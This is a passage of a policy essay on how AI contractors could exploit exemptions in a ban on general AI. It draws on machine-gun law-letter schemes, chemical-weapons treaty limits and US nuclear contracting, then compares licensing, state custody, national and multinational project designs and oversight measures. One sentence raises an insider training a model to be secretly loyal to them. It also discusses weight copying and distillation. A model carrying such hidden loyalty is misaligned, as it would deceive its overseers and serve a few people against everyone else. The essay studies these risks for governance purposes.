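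A jury convicted Wendt of making false statements, conspiracy and illegal possession of a machine gun, and he received five years in prison and a $50,000 fine. In March 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentence and every conviction except the one for possession. That charge concerned an M60 registered to the Adair police. Wendt had taken it to a public machine-gun shoot his business ran 57 miles from the town. He was off duty, and civilians paid for the ammunition they fired.

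Judge Ralph Erickson wrote that the statute doesn't define "authority", and that an ordinary person would not have had fair notice that a police chief lacked authority to bring the gun. AmmoLand's *Eighth Circuit Overturns Machine Gun Possession Conviction for Iowa Police Chief* (2026) reports that Judge David Stras thought Wendt's possession was lawful, while Judge Jane Kelly, dissenting on this count, thought it fell plainly outside any reasonable reading of the exemption.

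Most of what Wendt did was a breach, in the sense used for the loophole argument, because he got the guns by lying. His use of the M60 is closer to a loophole. He used a banned weapon, held under a state exemption, at his own company's commercial event, and the court found the law too vague to punish him for it. The court added that the exemption is "clearly unavailable to private citizens", so a lab executive would have a weaker claim than a police chief. But a lab under contract acts on an agency's authority for some purposes. If a ban left "authority" undefined, the lab's lawyers would surely make Wendt's argument about its other purposes.

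Wendt's scheme wasn't unique. Dorian LaCourse, the only full-time police officer in Addyston, Ohio, a village of about 1,000 people, signed false demonstration letters for two Indiana dealers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Indiana, in *Former Ohio Police Chief and Two Indiana Gun Dealers Plead Guilty*, the three men obtained about 200 machine guns, and a dealer resold some for five or six times the purchase price. LaCourse received a little over $11,500, or less than $60 a gun, and was sentenced to three years' probation, including six months of home detention. One of the dealers, Johnathan Marcum, was evidently also one of the two dealers Wendt had helped in Iowa.

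In 2023, a federal grand jury in Maryland made similar accusations against three dealers and the police chiefs of Coats, North Carolina, and Ray, North Dakota. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland alleged in *North Carolina and North Dakota Police Chiefs and Federal Firearms Licensees Indicted* that the chiefs signed letters for demonstrations they never expected to happen. One of the dealers, Larry Vickers, pleaded guilty and admitted keeping some of the guns in his own collection.

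Prosecutors lost another Maryland case. They had charged Frederick County Sheriff Chuck Jenkins with writing false letters for Robert Krop, who owned a local shooting range. According to Bearing Arms' *Biden's DOJ Drops Charges Against Maryland Sheriff Accused of Machine Gun Scheme* (2024), the government claimed that Krop made more than $100,000 renting the machine guns to customers. Krop's lawyer argued that the law never defined "demonstration". WTOP's *Federal prosecutors drop gun conspiracy charges against Frederick County sheriff* (2024) reports that a jury acquitted Krop on all counts after five hours of deliberation, and prosecutors then dropped the case against Jenkins. Bearing Arms, a gun-rights site, credits the acquittal to the argument about the definition, which is plausible, though only the jurors could confirm it.

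These cases don't show what share of law letters are false, because no one has published a count of the legitimate ones. The schemes went through tiny police departments that had full power to invoke the exemption and almost no need for the guns. None involved a manufacturer diverting weapons from a Pentagon order. An AI exemption limited to one or two large departments would create fewer opportunities for such schemes than one that covered every public body in the country.

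ATF has tried to check the letters more carefully. AmmoLand's *ATF Open Letter Machinegun Dealer Sales Samples* (2023) shows that in January 2023 the agency warned dealers it might contact the official who signed a letter. In slides on the subject, ATF tells dealers to explain why they need more than one gun of the same model, and it rules out adding to a personal collection as a reason. In May 2026, though, the agency proposed that letters no longer have to request a demonstration or justify the number of guns, according to a law firm's summary, *ATF Proposes Streamlining Machine Gun Transfer Procedures for Licensees*. The agency reasons that the statute requires only that someone possess the gun under the government's authority. Congress left the exemption vague enough for officials to tighten or loosen it without a new law.

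Even so, a machine-gun ban is much easier to enforce than a ban on general AI would be. Each gun has a serial number and can be in only one place, so an inspector can check the register against the guns in the police department's safe. The designs are old and widely known, so a supplier learns little from an official order that it couldn't learn elsewhere. Leaks also do less damage to a machine-gun ban. Two hundred extra guns are dangerous, but the ban would still achieve most of its purpose, whereas a single copy of general AI would give a company everything the ban was meant to deny it.

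### Nerve agents under a one-tonne cap

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is stricter because it has no general exemption for states. Each member agrees never to develop, produce or keep chemical weapons, and must prohibit people and companies in its territory from doing so. The closest equivalent to an exemption is permission to have small amounts of toxic chemicals for certain purposes.

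The Chemical Weapons Convention places its tightest limits on the chemicals in Schedule 1, which include sarin, VX and mustard gas. Part VI of its Verification Annex allows them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes testing gas masks and detectors, so an army that has renounced nerve agents may still need some.

| Where the chemicals are | Limit in the Verification Annex |
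|---|---|
| Everywhere in one state, taken together | 1 tonne at any time, and no more than 1 tonne acquired in a year |
| A single small-scale facility | No continuous production; vessels of at most 100 litres each, with a total of 500 litres for those larger than 5 litres |
| One other facility for protective purposes | 10 kg a year |
| Other facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each |
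| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne cap is tiny by military standards. The United States declared a stockpile of nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined. The cap applies to a country's total, including whatever companies make, so a defense ministry can't get around it by hiring one.

The government must approve each facility in the table except the small laboratories. It must also describe the facility to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that enforces the treaty, and report every year how much the facility made, what for, and what it plans to make next. The government must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work. OPCW inspectors then visit and may install monitoring instruments. These duties attach to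 the facility, so they apply whether soldiers, civil servants or a contractor's chemists run it.

The American ban on chemical weapons has an unusually narrow exemption that covers contractors. Section 229 of title 18 applies to "any person", but it lets the government and people it has authorized possess or transfer chemical weapons "pending destruction", though not develop or produce them. Teams led by the engineering company Bechtel used that kind of authority to hold thousands of tons of mustard gas and nerve agent at Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass, Kentucky. They finished destroying these last American stocks in 2023, while OPCW inspectors watched. The companies earned fees and gained some experience in destroying chemical weapons.

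There is no well-known case of a company diverting a Schedule 1 chemical from a declared facility for its own profit. The worst violations have come from governments. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017, four years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, built its own plant rather than relying on a state supplier.

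This impressive record is weak evidence that the same approach would restrain AI companies, because hardly anyone wants to buy sarin. A contractor that stole a kilogram would have no lawful buyer and could not use it in its other products. The convention is much more lenient with chemicals that industry needs. Thiodiglycol can be turned into mustard gas in a few steps, but factories also use it to make inks and dyes, and a plant may produce any quantity if the government declares output above a tonne a year. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make common plastics, has a declaration threshold of 30 tonnes.

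So negotiators relaxed the controls as commercial demand rose, even for substances that had been used as weapons. General AI would be hard to fit into this approach. If the people who want to ban it are right, it would be at least as dangerous as sarin, but demand for it would be far greater than demand for phosgene.

### Government plants with company operators

Nuclear technology is a better comparison, since it has both a catastrophic military use and a valuable civilian one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a near-monopoly. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and every plant that could make it in significant amounts. Companies couldn't own a power reactor. The act also made a broad category of information secret, including how to use nuclear material to generate electricity, no matter who discovered it.

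The commission didn't have the staff to run its plants and never seriously tried to recruit them. The act let it hire companies to produce nuclear material in facilities it owned, as long as they filed reports and allowed frequent inspections. Under this arrangement, which officials call "government-owned, contractor-operated", the companies employed the engineers and the state owned the buildings, machines and product. Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and General Electric made plutonium at Hanford, Washington.

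Companies had various reasons for accepting. DuPont, which built Hanford during the war, took a fee of one dollar to avoid being accused of profiting from munitions. AT&T ran the weapons laboratory at Sandia for more than 40 years without a fee. General Electric asked for more when it took over Hanford in 1946, and got the government to pay for a nuclear laboratory near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York. It was interested in the future market for nuclear power, which it could not legally enter at the time.

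The state also claimed what contractors invented. The 1946 act abolished patents on inventions useful only for producing bomb material or for atomic weapons, and the commission's contracts generally let it decide who would own the rest. Section 152 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the claim explicit. It gave the commission any invention useful in nuclear work that was made under a contract with it, even if it had paid nothing toward the invention, though it could waive its claim. By contrast, the Pentagon's standard terms for software leave ownership with the company even when the government has paid for everything.

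The most damaging leak of American nuclear secrets was to the Soviet Union, through spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but Fuchs worked for the British government and no company profited. A more relevant case for private suppliers is the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, that processed highly enriched uranium for naval fuel. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission's auditors could not account for more than 90 kg of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in that form as roughly enough for one bomb. Some American intelligence officials suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel, but no one proved it, and at least part of it had probably settled in the plant's pipes and floors.

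The auditors couldn't determine where the uranium had gone, but they knew it was missing because they had figures for what had gone in and what had come out. If an engineer copied a model's weights, the originals would still be there, and an inventory would show nothing missing.

### From submarines to power stations

The commission hired Westinghouse in 1948 to develop a reactor for submarines. The company's engineers worked at the government's Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh, under the close supervision of Captain Hyman Rickover. They chose a pressurized-water design, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel without boiling, then boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbines. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea with this kind of reactor in January 1955.

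By then the design was already being adapted for civilian use. Rickover's group had started work on a larger reactor for an aircraft carrier, but the Eisenhower administration cancelled the project in 1953 to save money. The commission continued it as a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Westinghouse designed the reactor, and the government owned it. A local utility, Duquesne Light, provided the site and the turbines, put $5 million toward the reactor, and ran the plant. Shippingport began supplying electricity in December 1957.

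Westinghouse then built a large private business by selling the same basic design, which it had learned to make under a state monopoly, to private customers. Its reactor for the Yankee plant in Rowe, Massachusetts, started up in 1960. In France, Framatome took a Westinghouse license and built most of the country's nuclear plants. Pressurized-water reactors are now the most common type in the world.

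This was a leak in the sense that the commercial plants, although they used low-enriched uranium and differed from submarine reactors in many other ways, relied on experience Westinghouse had gained at public expense on work closed to outsiders. Government ownership of Bettis didn't prevent that. Neither did the patent rules, since a competitor with permission to use an invention still had to learn how to make it work.

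But under the 1946 act, Westinghouse couldn't have built the Yankee reactor for a private owner, however much it knew. Congress changed the law in August 1954, after public hearings, to bring companies in. The new act let them own reactors under license and listed widespread participation in peaceful nuclear work among its aims. The commission also opened much of its secret reactor data to companies that applied for a permit. In 1958, it published a book describing Shippingport in detail, with Westinghouse and Duquesne Light as contributors.

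Under the test used for AI, the transfer was mostly a policy choice. Legislators knowingly permitted what they had earlier forbidden, and they kept control of the parts that worried them most. Companies still could not make or own bombs. The government owned the reactor fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, so even a licensed utility with excellent engineers depended on the government for uranium.

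The contractors had played a part in that choice, however. In 1951 the commission had let four pairs of companies study its secret reactor data to judge whether nuclear power could pay, and the participants went on to lobby for private ownership. When the market opened, experience in the naval program was a major advantage. Westinghouse's two American rivals in pressurized-water reactors, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, had both been naval suppliers. General Electric was a partial exception. It had also supplied the Navy, but its commercial boiling-water reactor drew more on civilian experiments at Argonne National Laboratory. A company could enter the business with research that the government had shared openly, but having held a government contract evidently helped.

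An exemption for AI contractors could end the same way, without anyone breaking or stretching the ban. A few labs would spend several years building general AI for the state. They would then be the best-informed witnesses at any hearing on whether to allow private development, and the best placed to profit if Congress allowed it.

### Copying and civilian demand

People who think an exemption can be safe might answer that the most important part of the nuclear ban held. Private contractors have helped to design, build and maintain American nuclear weapons for 80 years, and none has ended up with a bomb of its own. If the state can trust companies with warheads, it seems at first that it could also trust them with an AI model.

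One reason is that a model is much easier to copy than a bomb. A contractor that knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium for each one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a fast office connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in under half an hour. Running the copy would still take a lot of hardware, and inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges. That would hinder a thief with few chips, but not a frontier lab, which already has the hardware. The lab could also use distillation to reproduce much of the model's ability without copying the weights.

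The other reason is that companies have had no use for a bomb or a tank of sarin, which partly explains why the suppliers of these weapons have clean records. Where a market existed, private parties found ways to reach it. Police chiefs sold their signatures to help others obtain machine guns that fetched several times their cost, and reactor builders got the law changed. The sample is small, and the two cases differ greatly, since one was a crime and the other was national policy. But general AI would be useful to nearly every business, including the one that built it.

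Congress could also draw a line between civilian and military nuclear technology. The uranium in most civilian fuel is too dilute to make a bomb, so legislators could let private companies own power stations while the state kept the weapons. With general AI, a hospital might design a drug using the same model weights that an army uses to plan a cyberattack. A government could give civilian customers a restricted version, but the company supplying it would still need access to the full model, unless the state ran the service itself.

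## Ways to write an exemption that companies cannot exploit

Legislators could stop contractors from exploiting loopholes in a ban on general AI in five main ways. They could exempt nobody, license particular projects in advance, let only state bodies do the work, confine it to a single national project, or leave it to a body that several countries run together. Each design is meant to make at least one premise of the loophole argument false, and a ban could combine several of them. No legislature has enacted any of them for general AI, so the sample clauses below are only illustrations.

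### No exemption

> No person, company or public authority, including the armed forces and intelligence services, may develop, possess or operate general AI, or authorize anyone else to do so.

This clause removes the first premise, since a contractor can't rely on an exemption that doesn't exist. Naming the armed forces also prevents an agency from arguing that it is not a "person or entity", as it might under the Sanders–Casar bill.

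Under MIRI's draft agreement, each country promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The limits on training runs apply to governments and companies alike. Military data centers get less intrusive inspections but no exemption. Scher and colleagues suggest that sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and let foreign inspectors see less in person. They accept that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but they would still require proof that the chips aren't doing forbidden work.

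The cost is that a government gives up general AI even for emergencies, and has to let outsiders check its most secret computers.

The strongest objection is that states will refuse to sign, or will sign and cheat. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and lab researchers. No national security professional they interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. Harris and Harris cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's nuclear buildup. Distrusting rivals is part of a national security professional's job, so this agreement is not surprising, but these professionals would also advise a president on whether to sign. Harris and Harris concede that tamper-proof monitoring built into chips might make a deal possible, though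 they think it is years away.

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, propose agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to accept limits before the others. They still want countries to ban superintelligence unilaterally, because they think an uncontrollable system threatens the government that builds it. Delaying the obligations makes signing less risky but doesn't stop countries from cheating afterwards.

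A large program would be hard to hide. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a superintelligence project's energy use would reveal it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips. They are less confident that agencies could detect a few researchers developing a new method on ordinary hardware.

The MIRI draft also lets countries request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own military. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is modeled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. A no-exemption treaty would be more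 credible with a rule like that, although the United States and China might then be less willing to sign.

### Named projects with a license

> The ban does not apply to work that the licensing authority approved before the work began, if a company named in the license does it at the sites, for the purposes and within the period that the license states. Banned work that the license does not expressly permit remains an offense.

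A license requirement would undercut the first premise for every company without a license. A lab could no longer exempt itself by claiming a national security purpose or a connection with somebody else's contract, so the speculative model would be illegal from the first day of training. The clause's last sentence restricts license holders by making private use a crime if their license doesn't mention it.

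Under MIRI's draft, either member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's approval of a larger training run for safe civilian work. A domestic law could copy that veto by requiring the consent of someone other than the agency that wants the model, such as an independent regulator or a court.

A licensing law should also specify what happens to the model when the license expires. Otherwise, a company might still have a model that it can no longer legally hold, which would give it a strong reason to demand an extension. Sanders and Casar would have their new federal department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The same department could collect or erase a licensed model when a project ends.

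Licensing would take time, and the government would need staff who can judge a training plan. Most people who can do this now work for the companies that would apply. Foreign spies could use a public register of licensed projects to choose which buildings to watch, but if the register were secret, civilian inspectors couldn't tell a licensed project from an illegal one. The licensing authority could publish the names of licensed companies and keep the rest of the register classified.

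The most serious objection is that the licensing authority is part of the government that wants the model. Officials who believe they are in a race will be inclined to approve applications, and they might let a lab use the model privately in return for a lower price, which is what the ban was supposed to prevent. To avoid this, the statute should forbid private use and give the licensing authority no power to allow it.

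### State custody

> Anyone licensed to train general AI must do so in a facility that the state owns and controls. The state owns the resulting weights, data, inventions and records. No contractor may use them, or the model's outputs, for any purpose outside the project.

State custody targets the third premise, that what a company builds or learns stays useful to it elsewhere. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants would recognize much of the clause. AI needs extra rules on outputs and staff, because a company can use either to copy a model's abilities.

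To prevent distillation, the law could forbid anyone to train another model on the exempt model's outputs and require a log of everything that leaves the facility. The project could also plant odd but harmless phrases in the model's answers, so that auditors could test commercial models for them. This would mostly catch careless labs, because a careful one would rewrite the text before using it.

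A new training method is harder to control than a file. Scher and colleagues point to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets American agencies forbid patent applicants from disclosing or even using their inventions. Agencies have placed hundreds of these secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. Labs often keep their methods as trade secrets and never apply for patents, so a custody law would need to cover methods as soon as the project discovered them.

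The law might also bar engineers from training commercial models for, say, three years after they leave the project. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, an engineer's old method would by then need about 27 times as much computing as the best new one. But a ban would slow private research, so her knowledge might stay valuable for much longer.

The state would probably have to pay engineers while they waited. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, is a precedent. It gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work to reduce the risk that their skills would spread. MIRI's draft would also allow interviews with researchers and monitoring of where they work. Tracking a few hundred people from an exempt project seems practical, if intrusive.

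Strict security is expensive, slows the work and makes recruitment harder. Harris and Harris recommend building secure sites far from cities, and admit that some researchers won't want to leave San Francisco to live under close surveillance. They suspect that many of the best researchers would go anyway because they see the work as a calling.

The main objection to state custody is that rules strict enough to keep knowledge inside the project may also deter good engineers from joining. An engineer who accepts a three-year bar gives up the best-paid part of her profession. If the government can't recruit on those terms, it could shorten the bar and keep the other rules. Some know-how would then reach commercial teams, but the company still wouldn't have the weights or the outputs, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a working project.

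### A single national project

> Only the National AI Project may develop general AI. Companies and their employees may take part only under its direction, and may not keep or use any result except as Congress provides by statute.

The second premise, that the state relies on companies to do the work, no longer holds if the project hires the labs' engineers as public employees. It still holds if the project directs the labs as contractors, and preventing exploitation then depends entirely on supervision, which the fourth premise covers.

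The best-known call for such a project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission also wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Its plan would therefore expand the government's use of contractors instead of replacing them.

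Harris and Harris argue for government involvement on security grounds. They think China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, so any advance there may reach the Chinese military before the American one. Outsiders can't check much of this, because it rests on unnamed insiders and the published text is heavily redacted. Harris and Harris expect the Department of Energy would have to own a national project, given its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. Because most of the specialists they interviewed doubted that the government could run one well from day to day, they propose a public-private partnership in which officials supervise security and the chain of command, and the labs provide the technical skill.

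They also doubt that the government could pay for everything. They cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. That figure overstates the difficulty, since much of that infrastructure serves paying customers and a national project would not need to duplicate it. They suggest attracting private money by letting investors share the profits from any model the project can sell securely.

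Investors who receive only money are much like a contractor that keeps only its fee. But if a lab ran the service that sells the model in its own data center, a company would hold the model that the national project produced. Congress should specify in the statute who may host the model, so that it doesn't allow this by accident.

A president might try to create a national project without a ban in place first. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a possible route through the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The government could compel companies to accept defense contracts and direct so much computing power to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. It would also be a poor way to keep general AI from companies, because only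 the contracts would limit what the labs kept.

The strongest objection to a single project is that it concentrates power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that centralization is probably harmful on balance for this reason, but stresses that the question is very uncertain. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Its leaders would be closer to the president, and an insider could more easily train the model to be secretly loyal to themselves.

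Forethought also doubts that a single project would do much for security or for an American lead. The project's weights would be harder to steal, but China would try harder to steal them and might centralize its own work in response. However, Forethought is comparing one project with several regulated private ones, which a ban would already have outlawed. The realistic alternative might be two or three licensed contractors. Going from three projects to one would reduce competition less than going from a whole industry to one, but it would still remove the rivals best able to spot abuse.

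### A multinational developer

> Only the International AI Institute may develop general AI. No member state may develop it, or hire or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so.

This clause removes the first premise by leaving no national exemption for a company to use. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy and two co-authors proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, also includes a multinational laboratory within a wider treaty system. MIRI's draft would stop everyone first, but Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions later.

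Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the arguments for and against a shared project and includes a plain-English draft treaty. It is part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which Forethought describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

Companies could still exploit a multinational project through the institute's contracts. The institute would need chips, buildings and engineers, and its member countries would want their own companies to get the work. The European Space Agency places contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to what that country pays in. If the institute awarded training contracts the same way, labs in a dozen countries might learn how to build general AI. The institute would therefore need the same custody rules as a national program.

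This design would require members to share control of the technology and of every decision about its use. The United States would also have to give up a lead. The strongest objection is that a joint project takes more trust than a shared ban, and Harris and Harris found no trust even for ordinary cooperation. Under a ban, rivals need only stop and can watch each other do it, whereas in a joint project they would have to build a powerful system together and agree on its purpose. A country that expected to be outvoted would have good reason to keep a secret project at home.

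### Checks on exempt work

Licensing, state custody and a national project all need someone to check what the companies do. A statute could give an auditor with security clearance the right to inspect any model, training record or data center belonging to a licensed company, including those used for commercial work. The auditor should report to the legislature, because the agency that commissioned the model has little reason to look for problems with it.

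Permanent inspectors are normal in other industries. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two in each commercial nuclear power plant, and their own draft would allow auditors to work inside high-risk organizations. They also suggest having data center operators declare what their chips have computed, so that inspectors can check the declarations by rerunning some of the jobs. If a lab declared that it had trained a commercial model on public text but had secretly added text from general AI, the rerun should produce a noticeably different model. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences between runs of the same job on different hardware.

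Hastings-Woodhouse would have a national project's technical teams report to its leaders, auditors and risk monitors at three kinds of moment:

- at regular intervals, such as every quarter;
- each time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, grows by a set amount;
- whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance.

These triggers should help catch a dangerous model early, but a lab could set one off every quarter and still copy the model for its own business. To detect that, the law would need another trigger for when weights, outputs or staff move from the exempt project to the company's other work. The reports should also go to the legislature, and the license should lapse automatically if a report is late or incomplete. Without such a penalty, officials can give incomplete notices without consequence, as Hegseth did with Anthropic.

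Some warnings are too urgent for a quarterly report. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system established in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI project could use a similar channel to report that model weights had left the facility.

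She would also have Congress create a board of technical experts that could block the training of a new model. For exempt contract work, the board's members should have no financial interest in the labs. Harris and Harris would require the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to approve major decisions separately. They also want overseers to talk directly to engineers, because researchers and officials told them that some labs use their policy staff to filter the information that reaches the government.

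An engineer may be the first person to notice a breach. MIRI's draft would cancel any contract term that stops a worker from reporting a violation, and would protect contractors' staff and their families from retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative to speak for workers who want to stay anonymous. She would also loosen a legal test that protects disclosures about a "substantial and specific danger" to cover workers who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

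Even that test might not help an engineer who saw her employer using the exempt model to write commercial software, because that use might not lead to a catastrophe. The law should explicitly protect workers who report private use and let them take classified evidence to the auditor.

Finally, the penalties have to apply to the company, not just to an employee who copies a file. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill would do that, but a government's only supplier of general AI would know that the government would hesitate to use it.

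A smaller penalty that follows automatically might deter a lab better. The law could require a lab to delete every commercial model it had trained with exempt outputs. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. For a frontier lab, losing its best-selling model could hurt more than a fine. In case the executive didn't want to act against its own contractor, the law could also let competitors sue, since they would be losing customers to a product they could not lawfully build.

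### The designs applied to three cases

The installed tool and the adapted model need no exemption, so the table covers only the three cases that involve a banned system. Its entries apply to a state that obeys its own law and has joined any relevant treaty.

| Design | Government-held model | Company-held model | Speculative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
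| Named projects | Legal with a license; know-how may leave unless the law restricts it | Legal if the license names the company's site; private use is illegal unless the license permits it | Illegal |
| State custody | Legal; some staff knowledge may still leave | Illegal | Illegal |
| National project | Legal; companies keep only what Congress allows | Illegal unless the project lets a lab host the model | Illegal |
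| Multinational body | Legal only for the shared body | Illegal unless the body lets a company host the model | Illegal |

The speculative model is easy to outlaw, and every design does so by not letting a company decide for itself that it is exempt. The designs differ most on the company-held model. Licensing alone permits it, so a legislature that wants to prohibit it has to combine licensing with state custody.

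### Power left with the state

Each step that keeps general AI away from companies leaves more of it with the government. A lab that holds the weights can refuse the government's terms and go to court, as Anthropic did. If the government held the weights, the engineers could resign in protest, but officials would still have the model and would have no supplier's terms to work around.

Harris and Harris want America to get to superintelligence first, but even they warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They have the same fear about the heads of private labs. Scher and colleagues think that if a company built superintelligence on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Leaving the loophole open would therefore be a poor way to limit the state's power, since it would mostly give similar power to a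 few executives.

Forethought suggests spreading the benefits of a single project by letting many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell access. This might suit people who mainly fear dictatorship, but it would give those companies the system the ban was meant to keep from them. The state could instead keep the weights and sell access itself, which would help customers but leave the government in control.

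The state could also divide control of the model among its branches. The project could encrypt the weights and split the key among the agency, a court and an officer of the legislature, so that nobody could start the model alone. Forethought is skeptical of such arrangements, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A split key is somewhat harder to get around than a written rule, because the agency would need other people's active help. But it protects the model only while the weights stay encrypted, and a model in daily use has to be decrypted.

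Only a ban without exemptions avoids the trade-off, because nobody would have general AI. But if a government broke such a ban in secret, its project would have no license, auditor or board. Anyone choosing between a full ban and a strict license therefore has to judge whether a government is more likely to cheat undetected or to abuse a system it holds openly.
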